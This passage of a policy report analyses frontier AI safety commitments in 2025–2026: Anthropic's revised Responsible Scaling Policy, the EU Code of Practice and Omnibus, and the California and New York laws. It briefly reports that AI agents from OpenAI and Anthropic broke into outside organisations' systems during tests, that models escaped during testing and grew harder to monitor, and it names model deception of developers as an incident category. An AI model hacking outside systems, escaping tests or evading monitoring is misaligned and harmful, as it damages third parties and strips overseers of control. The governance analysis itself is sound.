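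OpenAI's conditions look the most demanding, but the one about overall risk is weaker than it seems. Once a dangerous model is on the market, a second one may add little to the overall risk, so a company could often meet this condition honestly. It would also have to stay only slightly more careful than the rival that triggered the clause. If every developer had the same clause, the others could lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful serious competitor.

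### Anthropic activates its ASL-3 safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who found ways around the classifiers, monitoring for new attacks, and limits on how fast data could leave the company's network. With those limits, a thief would need a long time to copy the model's weights.

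Anthropic kept its if-then commitment, which took work from people well beyond the safety team. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's products without slowing them too much, and staff had to decide which legitimate researchers should get exemptions. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, thought Anthropic would not have protected against misuse as well without a policy like it.

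But Anthropic had also made the commitment easier to keep. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that on 14 May 2025 the company narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

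Anthropic argued that the change fitted the danger. It said the biological threat at this level involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the classifiers than from theft by an employee. It added that few employees were capable of such a theft. This argument is plausible, but Anthropic could also have made it when it wrote the earlier standard. Karnofsky later judged that protecting the weights from sophisticated technical staff in the time available had been unrealistic. Anthropic therefore probably couldn't have met the broader standard on 22 May without delaying the model.

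Anthropic had earlier dropped a different deadline, on 31 March 2025. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it should have defined its ASL-4 tests before it had an ASL-3 model. It explained the change by saying that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. The same revision added detail about later thresholds, including one for helping state weapons programmes, but Anthropic still reached ASL-3 without the ASL-4 tests it had promised.

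Anthropic clearly complied with the ASL-3 commitment as worded when it released the model. The commitment only partly survived, because Anthropic kept the classifiers against misuse but weakened the requirement to stop insiders.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version dropped that language and separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do.

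| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Pause training and deployment | Publish an assessment of the risk; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Successive ASL tiers | Arguments that risk is low, without fixed lists of controls |
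| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one for replacing entry-level researchers | One threshold, for making two years of progress in one |
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; AI research |

Under the lower research threshold, which has been removed, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case", a reasoned argument that it had identified and reduced the risks from a model that reached the threshold. The new policy recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" at the higher threshold, but Williams and Freund note that Anthropic itself no longer commits to producing the affirmative case.

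The main addition was the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk, including any that conducts large-scale research without human involvement. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic believes the industry as a whole is creating high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to seek regulation. The report then needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

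Anthropic also committed to outside review, but only if a model crosses the research threshold and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's own officers, board or Trust decide whether the omissions meet that standard. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish criticism of the company's conduct. This is serious scrutiny, but the company could avoid it for a long time by judging that either condition had not been met.

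The other new document is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development at Anthropic and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Another is to test the company's defences more effectively than the hundreds of people in its reward programme do together. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments", but it will grade its progress and try not to lower goals merely because it has missed them.

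In place of the old competitor clause, Anthropic set out three situations in which its competitors' conduct would affect its own. Two of them could require a delay:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
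- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

A close race would fall between the first two cases. If Anthropic were slightly ahead and one of several rivals were careless, neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and couldn't show that every rival was safe. Under the October 2024 clause, Anthropic needed evidence that a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection before it could lower its safeguards. Version 3.0 reverses this default by requiring delay only when Anthropic has evidence that it has a clear lead or that every rival is safe.

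The second promise could still help if developers found a way to verify one another's safeguards. But a company can comply by waiting for evidence that never comes. If every developer adopted the same rule and none could inspect the others, they might all continue without breaking it.

### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic said in its announcement that ambiguous thresholds were one reason for the change. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would alert governments and other developers to a danger. The inconclusive biological tests were enough for Anthropic to add safeguards, but they made a weak case for asking everyone else to slow down.

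Politics was another reason. Anthropic had expected governments to become more willing to act as models approached the higher thresholds, but policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, with little federal progress on safety. The 2023 policy had assumed that governments would help, and when they did not, Anthropic was left with obligations it had hoped to share.

Anthropic's third reason was that some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND judged that meeting its highest standard, Security Level 5, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

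This example doesn't quite support Anthropic's change. The industry recommendations mostly call for security roughly in line with RAND's Level 4, one step below Level 5, so evidence that Level 5 is impossible doesn't show that Level 4 is too. Karnofsky's argument about time is more relevant. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from states within the next couple of years unless Anthropic stopped development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

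In the policy, Anthropic connects these reasons by describing a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The company could instead have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance would be easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That choice deserves some credit, because outsiders could notice the removal of a pause commitment much more easily than they could have noticed a loose definition.

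### How the policy changed again

Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times between April and July 2026. The first revision, on 2 April, partly answered complaints about the pause commitment by adding that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even outside the situations involving competitors. This wording, which also appears in version 3.4 (2026), makes clear that Anthropic may still pause but doesn't specify when it must.

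On 29 April Anthropic strengthened oversight by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers, where previously it only had to consult the Trust about them. This restrains the company more, because someone other than the chief executive can start a review before the research threshold is crossed.

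The May revision changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 covered a model that could significantly help a moderately resourced team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new version covers a model that can replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team would no longer need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The new threshold requires less harm, since an event comparable to COVID-19 now counts, but the model has to do more than provide significant help. It isn't obvious which threshold a given model would cross first.

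Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research twice, in April and July. By July, a model crossed it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold was also met if AI progress ran at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. This second test required that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend point to still faster progress. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

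METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October, mostly because of AI. Under the July wording, AI no longer has to account for the whole doubling, so the estimate is closer to meeting the threshold than it would be if only AI's share counted. But if AI greatly accelerated research while other sources of progress slowed, so that the overall rate stayed constant, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though some people would consider that case dangerous.

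The July version also narrowed internal access to complete Risk Reports. In version 3.0, Anthropic had promised the full text to all staff with ordinary clearance, but in version 3.4 it promises the full text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted copy to the others. Anthropic said it was growing and needed to protect sensitive information. In exchange, it must now disclose each redaction in the public version. The later revisions therefore loosened some commitments and tightened others, but none restored a definite promise to pause.

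### A broken promise or an honest correction?

Karnofsky defended version 3.0 mainly on its merits. He thought Anthropic knew too little about future models to choose good binding commitments years ahead, and that a bad commitment could take people away from more useful safety work. He also doubted that a pause by one company would persuade anyone. Because the evidence was so ambiguous, he expected a pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and to help its competitors gain staff and investment.

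Karnofsky argued that the pause commitment affected testing. Anthropic might have to stop work on a model if it declared that the model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so staff had a strong reason to conclude that it was still below the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, though he didn't believe it had led to an unreasonable decision. Bad news in a Risk Report carries no automatic penalty, so its writers can more easily be candid.

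This is a weakness of if-then commitments when the company with the most to lose also runs the test, but it could equally justify giving the test to someone else. Anthropic objected that hardly any organisations had the necessary expertise and independence. Under Version 3.0, the company has less to lose from assessing itself accurately, but it can also ignore a frightening result more easily.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic would have been unlikely to pause anyway and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They particularly liked the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before anyone outside the company knows about them. Anthropic had also kept its existing safeguards.

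But they expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy unacceptably risky models. Breaking a pause commitment would have attracted scrutiny, but if Anthropic reports a high risk and then justifies deployment, there might be little reaction. Anthropic also sets its own goals and grades its own progress. Williams and Freund wanted it to add firm promises that would be easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They added that Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since it believed that no developer could solve the problem alone.

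Critics who had taken the pause commitment as binding were more concerned that Anthropic had broken it than with whether the new policy was sensible. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that people had relied on the old policy when deciding whether to support Anthropic, and that breaking it made future agreements between developers and governments harder. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He considered the old policy unworkable and agreed with dropping it, but said Anthropic had benefited from people's trust in it and should be accountable for breaking its word.

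Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, provided a written example of what Habryka described when he rebuked someone who complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. He quoted the policy's commitment to pause whenever Anthropic's ability to build more capable models outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures. He also cited a promise to define the conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time Anthropic reached that level. The company dropped a similar promise in March 2025. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger maintained that he had been explaining where the lines were and had not promised they would never move.

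Hubinger's distinction is a fair reading of the policy's text, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it. It's a less convincing account of what a listener would have understood. People who ask when a company will pause usually want to know what it will do, and they can't learn much about that from a rule the company can rewrite before it applies. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally.

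The theory of self-enforcing agreements also supports the critics' argument. A developer that keeps promises requiring sacrifice gains a reputation that makes others more willing to restrain themselves. If it revises a promise shortly before it would have to make the sacrifice, they will reasonably trust its next promise less. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged the political environment and that the new commitments offered more transparency that outsiders could verify. Both sides could be right, since the reports may be more useful than the old promise even if fewer people now believe Anthropic's commitments.

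thezvi undertook to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, which makes the company's training delay of November 2026 relevant to this dispute.

### Competition, measurement or an escape clause?

Anthropic itself emphasised competition as the explanation. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. Version 3.0 fits this explanation well. Anthropic kept a duty to delay when it has a clear lead and would lose little by waiting, and also when its rivals are all taking comparable care. It removed the duty for close races, where it would lose the most by waiting.

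Karnofsky had started pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect and three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The change was not a sudden response to a rival's release. But Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years, so the company could foresee the burden of its commitments. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms also reduce what they ask of each other before anyone cheats, but they all adjust together, whereas Anthropic was reducing what it asked of itself.

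Measurement failures explain another part of the change. Anthropic had struggled to write fixed tests and lists of safeguards, and it had trouble with its research threshold again after February 2026. These difficulties are good evidence that it had practical reasons to replace the ASL tiers with broader arguments about risk.

Uncertainty about the tests does not by itself explain why Anthropic stopped promising to pause. In May 2025 the company responded to the same kind of uncertainty by applying the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and it could have kept that rule for later thresholds. The difference was that Anthropic could apply ASL-3 and keep developing models, while the same caution at the next level might have stopped development for years.

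The policy's text gives some support to the claim that the commitment was always conditional. It contained an exception from the beginning, which the October 2024 version broadened considerably, so nobody should have read it as a promise to pause whatever competitors did. But in February 2026 Anthropic amended the policy instead of invoking the exception. Invoking it would have required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall danger and make a case for regulation. The exception also applied only if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The amendment left Anthropic free to pass a threshold before any rival did.

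The best explanation for Anthropic dropping the pause commitment is therefore that it expected acting alone to put it at a disadvantage. After political setbacks, Anthropic could no longer expect regulation to bind its rivals, so that disadvantage looked permanent. The poor state of testing explains much of the new policy's form. The old exception mainly explains why critics can't point to a clear breach of the written terms.

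Version 3.0 passes the procedure test, because the board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic published the new text with a record of the differences. The change was not non-compliance either, because no model had triggered the pause commitment. The pause commitment failed the survival test, although the ASL-3 safeguards survived.

### Did other companies follow?

Developers borrow from one another's frameworks. OpenAI noted in April 2025 that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled ones Anthropic had introduced, and that Meta's framework had helped it choose which risks to track. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would copy version 3.0's weaker promise without its additional transparency.

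Google DeepMind was the first of the two main rivals to revise its framework afterwards, on 17 April 2026, and it did not simply copy Anthropic's retreat. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the new version an improvement overall, partly because it raised a security standard. But the analysis found the governance section thin and noted that the framework still relied on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

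Anthropic was to some extent following the others in how it treated competitors. Google DeepMind had called some of its safeguards industry-wide recommendations a year earlier, and OpenAI had adopted its competitor clause ten months before version 3.0. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

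The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from pause commitments, but this doesn't show that Anthropic caused them to do so. The companies faced similar competitive pressure, and two of them had made their restraint depend on their rivals' behavior well before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

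## From pledges to codes and statutes, 2025 to 2026

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, a California law on safety frameworks had been in force for almost eight weeks. The law didn't prevent this, because it lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new text with a justification. European rules for the most advanced models also applied by then, although no regulator could enforce them until August. A company can't abandon a law as easily as a pledge, but lawmakers have so far mostly required developers to test, publish and report, and have left them to decide how much risk to accept.

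### The European code

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Since August 2025, companies that offer a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model in the EU have had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in President Biden's executive order.

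These duties are too general for an engineer to know which tests to run, so the Act also provided for a code of practice. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. They took comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups on three drafts. Model developers had their own workshops with the drafters, which some campaigners considered privileged access. The experts missed their May 2025 deadline and published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

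The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. A signatory must write a framework with measurable capability levels, and may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under its own criteria. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. This is a form of pause commitment, and it still applied to Anthropic, a signatory, after the company removed the pause commitment from its own policy. A signatory can revise its framework, but it must record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

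OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter and said other parts of the Code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't exempt a company from the Act. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. By contrast, a company that declined the White House pledges in 2023 took on no duties. A careful developer in Europe therefore has less reason to fear that a rival will gain by refusing to sign, provided the Commission enforces the Act against both.

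### What the Commission has done with its powers

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the GPAI rules because its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

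Before then, the Commission could see the models only if developers chose to let it. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although Britain has no comparable AI law. At that stage, a good working relationship with a developer did more to get a regulator access than a law whose powers had not yet begun.

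That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Both companies briefed the Commission before making the incidents public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

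Some of these requests went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluations and how the companies monitor models in use. Euronews reported that the AI Office had found the voluntary disclosures of OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Some may not have had to comply yet, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027. Even so, the number suggests that quiet non-compliance is common under a statute too, at least while nobody can enforce it. But a regulator can demand an explanation, which Wang and colleagues could not do when they scored the White House pledges.

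It is unclear how far the Act covers the summer's incidents. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but it also requires providers of the most advanced models to deal with risks from developing them. If the exemption takes precedence, a developer would have few duties under the Act at the stage when its newest model is most likely to behave unexpectedly.

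In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. An open letter from three civil society groups and several researchers urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

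As far as public reports show, the Commission had only asked questions by early December. OpenAI had meanwhile replaced its flagship model. The Commission is building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), so it may move faster next time. It has the power to restrain a developer but little experience using it so far.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

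The EU also delayed a large part of the AI Act just before it was due to apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, and the part on AI took effect in late July 2026. The delay covers "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and education, or built into regulated products such as medical devices.

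| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Enforcement of GPAI duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

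The main official reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and several governments had not yet chosen their national regulators. The Commission also wanted to reduce the burden on European business, and industry groups had lobbied hard for a delay.

Faster AI progress doesn't explain the postponement very well, because the rules for ordinary business uses were postponed and those for the most capable models were not. The GPAI rules had the Code to support them and affected relatively few companies, most of the largest of which were American. The high-risk rules would have reached far more European employers, banks and manufacturers. These differences probably helped the GPAI rules avoid postponement.

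The Omnibus was an open revision, since the EU changed the dates through its normal legislative process and left most of the high-risk duties intact. It went from proposal to law in about eight months, which shows that lawmakers can amend an AI statute quickly when a deadline is close and enough of them want the change. They mostly eased pressure on companies, although they also tightened the law with the new ban.

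### What the American states require

In the United States, the states acted first. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must explain, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models and manages risks from its own internal use of AI. The law doesn't set the thresholds or the safeguards required when a model reaches one. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment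 of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

Under SB 53, a developer may rewrite its framework at any time. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law doesn't require the justification to be good, and no official has to approve it. A developer could therefore remove a pause commitment on Monday and release a model on Tuesday. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of the release, but it could wait up to 30 days after changing its framework to publish and justify the change.

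Until the company changes the text, however, the state can penalise it for breaking its own framework. This is the law's most important innovation, because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. It also gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for California, published in December 2025, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Other companies could also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document the state enforces.

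Vague wording still causes problems when a law makes a company's promises enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that it said the company's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI denied it. The two disagreed about what an ambiguous passage in the framework meant.

The penalties are small for the largest companies. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The EU could fine the same company as much as $600 million. A small fine may still deter a developer that fears bad publicity or an investigation, but it can't offset a large temptation to cheat.

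SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as death or injury from a loss of control. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, the developer might have nothing to report.

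New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The technology industry objected, and the final text scaled back the requirements, as Andrews reported for the privacy association IAPP. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and dropped the release ban.

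The final version also omits third-party audits and lowers the fines, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will need a framework that they review at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The RAISE Act was weakened before it took effect. Companies can negotiate over a bill's text before it becomes law, and strengthening it afterwards is much harder. The final Act is still firmer than a pledge, because one company can't repeal a law when it changes its mind.

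Illinois has its own transparency law, SB 315. All three state laws could soon give way to a federal one.

### One national rule or a federal floor?

Attempts to preempt state AI laws have repeatedly failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, and attorneys general from 22 states objected.

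In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep general laws on fraud and child protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws on how companies build models, but not those on how people use AI. The preemption would have lasted three years.

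Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would also have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. Neither California nor New York requires such audits.

The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills, and in July they introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act. In September the bill was still waiting for a hearing. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

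Supporters of a single rule say that differing state laws raise costs and slow American companies in their competition with China. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can in effect set policy for the other 49. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology think tank, argued in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that preemption gets harder as states adopt more laws. California has accepted a version of the argument for a single rule within its own borders, because SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on the risks it covers.

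Opponents say Congress has a poor record of regulating technology. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called state lawmakers a backstop when Congress stalls. Many opponents would accept a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. Amodei asked for such a floor in November, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

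The complaint that state laws differ is fairly weak for frontier safety. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and a developer can meet both incident-reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. State laws on discrimination, deepfakes and privacy vary much more, but the June draft would have left most of those in place while preempting state laws on frontier safety, where the two best-known laws had already converged.

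However, the draft was stricter than those laws in several ways, so it would probably have increased restraint at first. The danger would come later, as capabilities grew. If METR's time horizon kept doubling at its recent rate, it would grow roughly 500-fold in three years. The trend may well slow, but states could not respond to a new danger in model development even if Congress were deadlocked. The clause on employers' health plans that Hacker described blocked the states in a similar way.

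After the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses, Trahan began reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, too few to overcome a filibuster or a presidential veto, so a federal minimum standard will need Republican support. The state laws remain in force for now.

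### Four ways to keep a law current

California's fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous models as training methods improve. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack. SB 53 covers the model because it exceeds the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose also that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, which is close to some past estimates. After about eight months, another company could train an equally dangerous model with less than 10²⁶ operations. If that company had never trained a model above the threshold, it would have no duties under the law.

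The compute needed for the same ability would take almost three years to fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A lower threshold therefore lasts longer, but it also covers more models that pose little danger. SB 53's opening findings acknowledge that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary.

Revenue is an even less direct measure of danger, though a revenue test makes sense as a way to spare companies that can't afford to comply. New York's original bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for a model, but the final version uses California's test of $500 million in revenue. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train a leading model and avoid the heaviest duties because it had sold very little.

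| Law | Who can change the main threshold? | Other ways to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or national governments object | The Commission can designate a model below the threshold |
| SB 53 | The legislature | Yearly recommendations from a state department; duty to follow the company's own framework |
| RAISE Act | The legislature | A new state office can write rules; companies review their frameworks yearly |
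| June 2026 federal draft | Congress | The main duties expire after three years unless Congress renews them |

The EU's system of delegated updates is the closest to the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, which let the parties tighten a target without ratifying a new treaty. The Commission can amend the compute threshold, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the governments object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, with advice from a scientific panel that has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. These powers reduce the risk of drift considerably, but only if officials notice a dangerous model and are willing to act on it.

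New York has delegated less. Its new office within the Department of Financial Services can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). An agency can usually write a rule faster than a legislature can pass a bill, but only within the powers the legislature gave it.

California relies more on review dates. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions. The legislature can ignore the advice, so opponents of a change only need to prevent a vote. The yearly report would at least make public any gap between the definitions and current AI systems.

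Requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks takes the least work from lawmakers. If a developer discovers a new danger and adds it to its framework, California can enforce the new promise immediately, whereas a statute with a fixed list of risks would need an amendment. But the developer can weaken the framework just as quickly, so the requirement works best alongside a minimum standard that the developer doesn't control. The EU comes closer to this, because the Commission can decide that a framework falls short of the AI Act even if the developer has followed the framework exactly.

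An expiry date puts more pressure on lawmakers than a review does, because a temporary law lapses if they deadlock, whereas a permanent one stays in force even if it is outdated. Under the June draft, the audits and the preemption of state laws would have expired together. Safety advocates would have lost the audits and developers their protection from state laws, so both would have had a reason to negotiate a replacement.

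## Stronger models, security incidents and the first pauses, April to August 2026

While Congress was debating preemption, Anthropic trained a model that could find unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. On 7 April 2026 the company announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not put it on general sale. Only a limited group of organisations that maintain important software would get access, and they could use the model only for cybersecurity work. They included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

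The scheme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

### A restriction that no framework required

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the company's safety framework didn't require this restraint. None of the framework's thresholds covered hacking, and Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk in the areas they did cover remained low. The company could therefore have sold Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking its policy.

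The gap partly reflects how Anthropic defines a catastrophe. Its safety policy covers existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. The separate framework it uses for regulators defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, which a large cyberattack could do without threatening civilisation. But the first danger serious enough to keep an Anthropic model off the market was missing from the company's main list of dangers. The Montreal Protocol had a similar limit, since its quick procedure worked only for chemicals already on its list. Because Anthropic needed nobody's consent, it could act faster, but it could also have lifted the restriction at any time.

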